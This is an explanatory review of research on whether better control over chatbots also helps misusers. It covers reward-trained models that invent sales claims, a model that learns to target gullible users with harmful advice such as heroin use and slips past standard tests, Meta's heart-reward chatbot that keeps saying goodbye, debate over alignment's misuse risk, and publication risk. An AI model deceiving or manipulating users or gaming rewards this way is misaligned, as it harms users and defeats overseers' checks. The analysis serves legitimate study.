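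### Harm that nobody asked for

Hackenburg and colleagues' training produced inaccuracy without rewarding it. El and Zou (2025) looked for the same pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete at writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news.

The training procedure was the same in all three. The model wrote two versions of a message, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each picked the one they preferred, and the model then trained on the winner. The table below covers a variant in which the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the two versions. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model was above 50%, in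 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But the simulated customers saw only the two messages, not the product description, so the model was not penalised for inventing details and sometimes won the comparison because of them.

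The evidence is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. El and Zou correctly report a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media falsehoods, but the rise starts from a very low base. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training variants. If each percentage is calculated from the 1,024 test items in its task, the changes in the sales task amount to three or four pitches, and the increases in the election task are each less than one and a half standard errors. Only the rise in Qwen's social media falsehoods, at about four standard errors, is clearly more than noise. Llama's falsehoods on the same task fell.

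The experiment shows that rewarding popularity can, but does not always, produce falsehoods. Falsehoods can also increase with little gain in success, as when Qwen's pitches became slightly more misleading but sold hardly any better.

In one part of the study, real people compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), while the simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which pitch people would favour, at least for this model and task. El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the trained model's descriptions because of the false claims.

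Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found more alarming conduct, but only with simulated users. The reward was users' approval, expressed as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which a company might reasonably want to increase. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round the model held many conversations, and they trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones.

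Within a few rounds the model behaved badly in all four settings the researchers built. As a booking assistant, it told users that their table was reserved when the booking system had failed. When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it encouraged them, in one case telling a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin would be fine. It talked undecided users into risky choices by leaving out the consequences, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme. The simulated users rewarded each response, either because they could not see that the booking had failed or because the model told them what they wanted to hear.

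Because most people do not reward a chatbot for recommending heroin, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of the users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users and gave harmful advice only to them, while treating the other 98% properly. In one pair of conversations, a man described losing his temper at work and snapping at his wife. When the notes about him described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

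Those notes made the task easier than it would be with real users, who are not labelled as gullible. In further tests, where half of the users were open to manipulation, the model also succeeded with subtler clues, such as small differences in a user's first message, though in some cases it had slightly more trouble. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have many such clues.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful conduct. They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it also taught the booking assistant to replace lies about reservations with a less obvious tactic, talking users out of making them. For example, it suggested to a man who wanted a film festival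 pass that so many subtitles might be tiring.

Standard tests would not have caught the problem. Models trained on user approval often scored about the same as before on public tests of flattery and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, their scores did not change. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the models still gave harmful advice. A company could train such a model, run the usual tests and release it without knowing it was harmful.

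Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it, so their experiment does not measure how often this would happen among real customers. The result is still directly relevant to methods that can optimise any reward, because Williams and colleagues attribute it to the feedback rather than the algorithm, and early trials with a different algorithm gave similar results. If they are right, a better method for raising the reward would make the manipulation more effective, whoever used it.

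Even an ordinary update can make a model more persuasive and less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. They could not see what OpenAI had changed in the training, so nobody outside the company can say whether a reward caused the difference.

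None of the trainers in these experiments wanted to deceive customers or exploit vulnerable people. Restricting a method to people with good intentions would therefore prevent only some of the harm it can do.

### Rewards that miss their target

A reward can also fail the person who chose it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with real users at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply they love, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers wanted a sign of satisfaction that was easy to count, and they chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to be active a week later.

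The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Each version answered at least a million messages from the public.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 1,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
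|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heavier weight brought 28% more hearts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 37%. The gain from the lighter weight is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

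The researchers had picked hearts as a sign of people who come back. But people often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. In one exchange, the user had just said hello, and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. In the most heavily trained version, some conversations consisted of one farewell after another while the user typed gibberish.

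Han and colleagues state in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held steady, but in their own results the version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score. The reward model also barely distinguished true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. The separate safety reward was meant to counter this.

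PROBE-RPO had a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for making the simulated person more receptive, it won full agreement in 19.2% of scenarios, although many more ended in conditional agreement. It had learned to make the simulated person warm to a proposal without committing to it. Rewarding only the final decision raised full agreement to just 24.2%, and about half the conversations ended undecided. Combining the rewards produced the 52.5%, but full agreement fell to 30.0% when the researchers doubled the weight on receptiveness.

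These failures offer some protection against misuse, because a swindler who copies a published method and uses the first reward that comes to mind may well end up with a chatbot that sells nothing. The protection is weaker against anyone who can make a few attempts. Liu and colleagues found their balance by trying three weights. The Meta team compared three versions and preferred the middle one, although it too said goodbye more often than the original and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

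Users' ratings would not alert a trainer to the kind of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, because they go up as the advice gets worse. A swindler, by contrast, would notice if a chatbot sold nothing, because no money would arrive.

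## Does better control over a chatbot help misusers too?

Meta's researchers wanted a chatbot that people would come back to, but theirs kept saying goodbye. Alignment research tries to make models do what their trainers want, so any progress could help a swindler as well as Meta. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that better control over AI brings its own dangers. They mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, but much of their reasoning also applies to a chatbot that sells warranties.

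### An argument from the meaning of "aligned"

Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. If they want to dominate other people, it will try to help them, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to succeed. On this definition, an AI that refused its operators' harmful requests would be less aligned.

Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the risk of misuse depends on whom the AI is aligned with, a group they call A. If A contains only the operators, an AI that pursues A's goals has no reason to avoid harming anyone else. But A could contain every being whose interests matter morally, so the definition of alignment alone does not prove that alignment makes misuse more likely.

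In the kettle example, a chatbot aligned only with the shop would use whatever pressure works. One aligned with both the shop and its customers would have to weigh the shop's £15 against the customer's, and someone would have to decide how. So the reply shows that a harmless kind of alignment is conceivable, but not that anyone knows how to specify it.

It also protects people only while the target stays the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the techniques that give an AI its goals can also overwrite those goals, and that many parties can apply these techniques. Even people in the original group A may therefore face misuse. This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a trade-off between misaligned AI and misused AI is likely in practice, although it doesn't follow from the definition. Reward-agnostic methods are a clear case, because they have no target until someone supplies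 a reward.

### Fixed goals and goals that follow their owner

How easily a new owner can redirect an AI depends partly on whether its alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI has goals that match its target's current goals, and it keeps them even if the target's goals change. A dynamically aligned AI's goals change with the target's. Suppose a shop trains its chatbot to explain warranties honestly, and a new owner wants to sell as many as possible. A statically aligned chatbot keeps explaining them honestly until the owner retrains it, while a dynamically aligned one starts selling as soon as the owner wants it to.

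Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that static alignment makes catastrophic misuse less likely, because a long plan requires an AI that keeps following its owner as the plan develops. But static alignment can become misalignment when people's goals change and the AI's do not. They leave open whether current techniques produce static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behaviour changes with new instructions, whereas training it to match a collection of human preferences looks static.

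Dialogue Action Tokens combines static and dynamic alignment. A trained planner is static because it optimises the reward it was trained on, but an owner with suitable records can train a replacement in ten minutes. This gives the owner something close to dynamic alignment, while the customer has no say in either planner.

Some safety research aims to make AI corrigible, which means that people can correct its goals after building it. Anyone who can correct those goals can also replace them with worse ones. A very capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might prevent most of it, but few customers want an assistant that resists them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that today's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could resist misuse, because they give attackers more openings than ordinary chatbots do.

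### From easier control to more harm

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, sets out the steps that lead from easier control to a more dangerous world. The paper is about language agents, programs that use a language model to reason and that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had recommended this design as a safer one, because owners can state a goal in words instead of devising a reward function and can read the agent's plans. Yum accepts that it makes alignment easier and builds the objection on that. In general terms, the argument runs:

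1. The technique makes it easier to align AI with human intentions.
2. If so, it also makes it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to lead to harm.
3. If so, people are more likely to build harmful AI, and the technique will probably do more harm than good.

Any alignment technique that works gives misusers better control over a chatbot too, but this is only partly true of reward-agnostic methods. They raise a score, which may be a poor measure of what its author intends, as the Meta team found. They give full control only to people who can express their goal as a reward.

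It is hard to deny that a general technique for steering a model toward human intentions can also steer it toward harmful ones. The researchers who developed Constitutional AI, Anthropic's way of training a model with feedback from another model, acknowledged this about their own work, and the experiments with changed rewards support it. The usual safeguard is to train models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a misuser, since a model that lacks them is much less dangerous. Llama 3.1 Base, for example, drifted from George W. Bush to gambling law and would be of little use to a misuser. Training for harmlessness makes a model less useful for misuse, but a small amount of further training can remove this effect.

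The last premise makes two claims. The first is that people will build more harmful AI. Yum argues that they have strong incentives to do so, since armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminals want money. Careless and misinformed people may also give an AI harmful goals. This claim is plausible, though how many more harmful systems would result depends on what these people can already do without the technique.

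The claim that the technique will do more harm than good is much harder to establish. Yum gives three reasons for it and calls them speculative:

- Some harms are irreversible. An engineered disease could end humanity, whereas no benefit of AI could guarantee its survival.
- Useful systems, such as programs that detect cancer, have to pass tests and win approval, which misusers can ignore.
- Causing harm is easier than sustaining a benefit.

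These reasons apply better to biological weapons than to sales chatbots. Fraud is serious, but it does not threaten human survival. An honest shop also doesn't usually need a regulator's approval before its chatbot discusses its products, so swindlers have less of a head start.

### Who can use which technique

The risk depends heavily on who can apply a technique, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare the access that three ways of changing a finished model require. Anyone who can send messages to a chatbot can try jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get round its restrictions. RLHF requires at least a service through which customers can train the company's model further. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, is available only to the developers unless they publish the weights or someone steals them. Dialogue Action Tokens needs the same access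 as representation engineering.

The methods that act directly on a closed model's internals are available to the fewest people. Publishing the weights gives every user as much access as the developers have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. But they note that open weights help independent safety researchers, and that keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power, which is a major source of misuse risk.

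Developers could misuse a model more easily than anyone else because they have no restrictions to get round. They currently train their models to refuse some requests no matter who makes them, but this depends on their goodwill or on someone supervising them, and a government or an owner could pressure them to stop.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that robustness research, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when people give it unusual or hostile inputs, might avoid the trade-off. They see no comparably direct path from this research to a catastrophe caused by misuse, because it does not give the model new goals. If it succeeded, users could also no longer jailbreak the model.

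This is a good reason to expect less misuse by users, but not by developers. If a developer trains a chatbot to conceal a massacre, robustness will help it keep doing so even under persistent questioning. Robustness strengthens whatever goals the model already has, so it too is useful to whoever chose them.

### Censorship with the tools of safety

Ball and Hackemann are mainly concerned about misuse by governments and developers, and describe alignment methods as purpose-agnostic. They fear censorship, in which a model withholds information, and manipulation, in which it distorts what users believe. They compare three kinds of control over a model by what each requires and how deeply it works. The last row of the table below adds an example of each from the press reports they cite.

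| | Filtering the original training data | Further training | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
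| Depth of the effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |
| Reported example | Keyword lists for removing political text | Questions a model must refuse | New instructions for Grok |

Most of the examples come from China, where rules introduced in 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same method to train their models to refuse a different list of requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions.

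Controls at run time can block answers that training failed to prevent. Journalists from the *Financial Times* saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when people wrote in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship had shaped much of the available text in that script.

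Their main example from a democracy is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon changed. Ball and Hackemann say it was deliberately realigned to promote Musk's political agenda, including claims about an alleged white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from its system prompt, a set of hidden instructions. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler and make antisemitic remarks.

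These cases are good evidence that methods developed for safety also serve censors and owners with an agenda. They are weaker evidence that improving the methods makes misuse worse, because most relied on simple means: keyword lists, lists of questions and a few lines of instructions. Grok's praise of Hitler is, if anything, an example of poor control. An owner with more precise tools might have produced the intended bias without the scandal, and the public might have found the bias harder to notice.

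Ball and Hackemann consider two opposing views. One is that these dangers are so great that alignment research should stop. A libertarian might argue instead that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", much like the VPNs that people in repressive states use to reach blocked websites.

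Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because missing or faulty alignment already does harm. They cite press reports of suicides linked to chatbots, expect criminals to exploit models without safeguards, and think mistakes will become more serious as AI acts with less supervision. A halt would also do little about the cases of censorship they describe, since the censors already have the methods they need.

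The opposing view is that Ball and Hackemann exaggerate the risk, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and because courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act restrict manipulation in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws require a state that is willing and able to enforce them, even against foreign companies. Many countries have no such laws, and the US constitutional right to free speech might even protect a company that slants its own chatbot.

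Censors do not depend on alignment research, because they can ban chatbots. But a ban is visible and leaves people without the service. Alignment methods can help a censor produce a domestic chatbot that answers most questions well and avoids a few subjects, which gives people less reason to look for an alternative.

### The alignment paradox

So far the concern has been that misusers can apply a technique to their own models. West and Aydin (2024) add in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that aligning a model may also make that model easier to misalign. They argue that a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad to behave well, and that developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad. Better alignment sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learned. An adversary may then find it easier to reverse the model's values while leaving its other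 abilities intact.

The drug company's toxicity score and the vector for removing flattery fit this pattern. In both cases, it was difficult to isolate a quality but easy to reverse it.

West and Aydin say only that better alignment "may" have this effect, and their caution is justified. A language model learns a great deal about bad behaviour from its original training text, so alignment might not be what makes the reversal possible. Misusers also rarely want to reverse all of a model's good behaviour. A swindler needs a chatbot that obeys the swindler, stays polite, remembers what the customer said and deceives only about the product. A model with all its good behaviour reversed might deceive the swindler too. The paradox is most worrying where developers have isolated a narrow quality that somebody would like to reverse, such as honesty about prices or a refusal to flatter.

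### The harm that better control prevents

A fair assessment must also count the harm that poor control causes. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply to Yum, agrees that making AI easier to align may make it easier to misuse, but rejects the conclusion that alignment is likely to make the world less safe. Yum had listed good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI, from better cancer detection to mass surveillance, and judged that the bad ones might weigh more. Kirk-Giannini objects that many of these will arrive with or without better alignment, because they depend on general progress in computer vision and language models. Only the difference that alignment makes should count. In symbols, the quantity to estimate is

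Σᵢ [ P₁(i) V₁(i) − P₀(i) V₀(i) ]

Here i indexes the possible outcomes, P is the probability of each outcome, and V is its value, which is negative for a harm. The subscript 1 stands for a world with the alignment technique, and 0 for a world in which AI research continues without it. An outcome with the same probability and value in both worlds cancels out of the sum, however terrible it is.

The sum also has to include every important outcome. Kirk-Giannini notes that Yum's list omits the main outcome alignment research aims to prevent, a catastrophe in which people lose control of a powerful AI. Yum discusses misaligned AI elsewhere, but argues that its failures are often harmless, as when a translation program garbles a name, whereas an AI built to do harm will do it reliably. Kirk-Giannini replies that the worry is about capable systems that competently do something nobody intended,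 not comical errors by simple programs.

Some of the evidence from chatbots supports Kirk-Giannini here. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval was good at singling out vulnerable users, which no real company would have wanted.

The two sides disagree mainly about quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 honest shops and 10 swindlers each train a sales chatbot. With a poor technique, 50 shops mislead their customers by accident, and 2 swindlers get a chatbot that works. A better technique reduces the accidents to 10 but lets 8 swindlers succeed.

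| | Poor technique | Better technique |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that mislead by accident | 50 | 10 |
| Swindlers who succeed | 2 | 8 |
| Total harm if every such chatbot does 1 unit | 52 | 18 |
| Total harm if each swindler's chatbot does 10 units | 70 | 90 |

The better technique prevents 40 accidents and enables 6 frauds. It reduces total harm if a fraudulent chatbot does less than about seven times as much damage as an accidentally misleading one. Nobody has measured the real figures, so neither Yum's pessimism nor the opposite view has firm support.

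The table also leaves out the ordinary benefits of control. Stating a goal in words lets people who cannot program use AI, and it avoids some failures of reward design. Yum describes an artificial agent whose task was to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it turned the brick upside down. A tutor who can explain what a lesson should achieve is less likely to get such a result.

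Misusers also benefit from this convenience. Yum adds that readable plans could reassure an organisation that would otherwise fear an accident with its own weapon. Yum still thinks it would be too rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents altogether. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise think that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse.

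The case for control is strongest for techniques that help people get what they intend. A method that only raises a score prevents accidents if the score is well chosen, but can cause them if it is not. Researchers who release such a method therefore cannot assume it brings all the safety benefits of alignment.

### Does generality add danger?

A method that can optimise any reward can help tutors, fraudsters and censors. To estimate the harm, one would multiply the number of people pursuing each harmful purpose by how much the method raises their chance of success and by the damage they do if they succeed, then add up the results for all such purposes. Generality adds more purposes to this sum but does not make the method more dangerous for any one of them. A tool built for fraud might well work better for that purpose than an adapted general method.

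A general method therefore adds danger when it reaches misusers who had no adequate tool for their purpose. If they all had one already, the method only replaces many tools with one. It adds benefits in the same way, by reaching well-meaning users who lacked a tool, so we can't tell from a method's generality alone whether it does more good than harm.

But a method that can optimise any reward helps most where success is easy to score, so its benefits and harms are spread unevenly. This favours censors, who can count a chatbot's refusals to discuss a forbidden subject, and anyone selling something, honestly or not. Tutors gain less because their success is harder to score.

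Researchers could reduce this imbalance by publishing good rewards, such as a reliable test of whether a reader has understood an explanation, for goals that are hard to score. But a seller who wanted to keep customers from understanding a contract could reverse even that reward.

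## How much does publishing a method add to what misusers can already do?

The number of misusers who gain a new tool from a published method depends on what each of them would have done without the publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) builds a framework on this question. It compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to stop them.

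The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of research, such as better tutoring. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore treat its result as one factor in deciding whether to publish. They accept that researchers may be right to publish work that helps misusers more than defenders if its other benefits are large enough.

### What misusers gain from a paper

Publishing a method doesn't help misusers who would have had it anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Some misusers could discover a method themselves, and one capable fraudster may supply it to many others. Another research group might also publish the same idea, but Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard that possibility.

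Experts would fairly likely have had Dialogue Action Tokens (DAT) even if the method had not been published. Prefix tuning, TD3+BC and the weights of Llama 2 were all public before June 2024, so Li and colleagues mainly contributed a way to combine them and evidence that it works. A professional engineer who trains language models might have found the combination too. But someone who could have found it would not necessarily have looked, and evidence that a method works may persuade a misuser to spend time on it.

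The assessment should also include less capable misusers. A government that runs propaganda campaigns may employ researchers who don't need the paper, but many other misusers have less talent and computing power.

Misusers must also be able to absorb and apply the research. Shevlane and Dafoe say this depends on whether misusers will read and understand the work, how much of the information they need is in it, and how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used for attack.

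Few scammers read machine-learning papers, but this is becoming less of a barrier because AI agents can turn a written description into working code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have become much more capable since then.

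The DAT paper explains how to train a planner, but a swindler also needs a reward for selling, a supply of customers and a way to take their money without getting caught. Still, someone who knows how to train a tutor knows almost everything about how to train a salesman, because only the reward has to change.

The people who gain most are therefore those who can use a paper but could not have produced its contents. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps everyone else who can apply it. If the release includes a program that anyone can run, the zone extends down to "script kiddies", a computer security term for people who run attacks they could not write.

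Different parts of a release also help different people. An original idea matters most to skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code matters most to less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights to those who cannot afford the training. DAT's reinforcement learning takes less than ten minutes once the conversations exist, so a trained planner would save a scammer little computing time. Ready-made code and a reward model for selling would save much more work.

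### What defenders gain from it

Defenders, too, may already know what a paper contains or be unable to use it. A paper can help them by giving them an idea for a defence or alerting them to a hidden danger, but an alert about an obvious danger adds almost nothing. Defenders don't need a paper about steering to realise that a shop might train its chatbot to sell, although a paper could show them how cheaply the shop can do it.

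Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that affect only the defenders' side:

- **Resources for finding a defence.** Publication may lead more people and organisations to work on the problem. Companies that host chatbots have money and staff for this, while their customers have neither.
- **Whether an effective defence exists.** A weakness may be a superficial fault or a basic part of how a system works. Defenders may be able to detect an attack but not stop it. In the case of steering, defences exist against some uses, such as attacks on other chatbots, but there is no complete defence against persuasion.
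- **The cost of spreading the defence.** A bank can delay suspicious payments for all its customers at once. Teaching people to recognise a manipulative chatbot means reaching each of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misusers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned about the factors involved but did not measure them, and they call their analysis preliminary.

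### An example with 1,000 would-be misusers

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose that 1,000 people want to run a manipulative sales chatbot. Of these, 100 would build a steering method without any help, and 850 could not use a paper about one even if they read it. The other 50 could use the method if they read the paper, but would not build it on their own. Publishing the paper therefore raises the number of misusers who have the method from 100 to 150.

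Now suppose the researchers also release a program that runs with a single command, and 250 of the 850 can use it. The number who gain from the publication grows from 50 to 300.

| | Nothing published | Paper only | Paper and easy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would build the method anyway | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from the publication | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Still cannot use the method | 900 | 850 | 600 |
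| Have the method | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Share of harm that new defences must prevent to break even | – | 33% | 75% |

The last row assumes that everyone who has the method does the same amount of harm. Let B be the number who would build it anyway, G the number who gain from the publication, and d the share of all harm that defenders can prevent because of the publication. Total harm returns to its original level when

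(B + G)(1 − d) = B, which gives d = G / (B + G)

With the paper alone, d is 50/150, or a third. With easy code, it is 300/400, or three quarters. Publication can reduce harm below its original level only if the better defences also stop some of the 100 people who never needed the paper. The case for publishing is strongest when most misusers already have the method. If 900 misusers would have built it anyway and 50 gained it from the paper, defences would have to prevent only about 5% of the harm, compared with all of it if no misuser could have built the method without the paper.

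The result also depends on how much harm each expert does compared with each newcomer. If each of the 100 experts does ten times as much, the break-even share falls to about 5% for the paper and 23% for the paper with code. In both cases, d includes only protection that exists because of the publication. A fraud filter that a bank would have installed anyway does not count towards d.

### Marginal risk

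*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for models with open weights. It defines marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The choice of comparison matters because a steered chatbot may be much more persuasive than an email template but hardly more persuasive than a chatbot with good instructions.

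Their assessment has six steps. Applied to a steered sales chatbot, it might look like this:

| Step | What an assessor would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse the method and how, such as a small fraud ring with a fake insurance website |
| Existing risk | How much the ring already makes with human callers or an unsteered chatbot |
| Existing defences | How much of this fraud banks and consumer law already prevent |
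| Evidence of marginal risk | How many more sales steering brings than a well-written instruction |
| Ease of new defences | Whether banks and websites could adapt to the additional fraud |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether results with simulated customers hold for real ones |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuses such as disinformation and voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Those six had not shown that open models made the misuse worse, though this did not mean they were wrong.

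They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models let people without special skills make such images of a chosen person, some of these models ran on a phone, and banning them was no longer feasible.

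People who would misuse steering already have a simple alternative, as the attackers did, but the harm falls on individuals who can do little to protect themselves, as with the images.

Such judgements can go out of date quickly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI tools in real cyberattacks. An assessor could no longer rely on the absence of evidence, although the later report does not show that open models caused the change.

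Official attitudes to marginal risk have also become more cautious. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way. In the second, Bengio and colleagues call it "one approach" and warn that small increases can add up. If ten successive papers each raised swindlers' takings by 7%, each would look harmless compared with the one before, but together they would nearly double the takings (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97).

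Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem. They reject the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and they disregard the chance that somebody else will publish it, because every author could use such arguments. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt, and to consider the methods likely to grow out of a paper as well as its present weaknesses. Some critics of OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2 argued that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness. DAT's need for a good reward may also be temporary, since Yu and colleagues' reward model is already available for social goals.

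Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single paper changes, but it is a poor basis for a rule that many authors will follow. Each paper can add little enough risk to be published under the rule, even if the papers together lead to a result that nobody would have approved at the start.

The framework is also not enough to decide whether to release something. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it does not weigh the risks against the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

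### Compared with a written instruction

The obvious alternative to steering a chatbot is to tell it what to do, which takes no training and no access to the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Each test used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, bring each concept into their answers to unrelated requests. A language model wrote the instructions, so this option required little skill in writing prompts.

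Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it dealt with the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

This average is low if any rating is low, and it counts as zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore scores zero if the model repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question. The table below averages the results for the two layers tested in each model.

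| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Light retraining (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Written instructions worked much better in the larger model, while none of the steering methods improved noticeably. If this pattern continues in still larger models, it should reduce the advantage misusers can get from steering.

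The lowest figures in the table may understate how well the method can work. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and somebody has to choose the feature that matches the desired concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that a better way of choosing features made the method perform nearly as well as LoRA. But LoRA itself performed slightly worse than written instructions in the smaller model and much worse in the larger one.

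Newer steering methods have nearly caught up. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small attachment to a frozen model that makes it follow a written instruction more or less strongly, according to a number α that the user sets. The researchers derive the training target from the model's own behaviour with and without the instruction:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α

Here π_base gives the probabilities of the next token without the instruction, and π_prompted gives them with it. At α = 1 the target equals π_prompted, and at α = 2 it exaggerates the instruction's effect. The attachment learns to reproduce this target by adjusting the model's internal activity at every token. Training it for Gemma-2-9B took about four hours on one data-centre graphics processor and required no examples of good answers.

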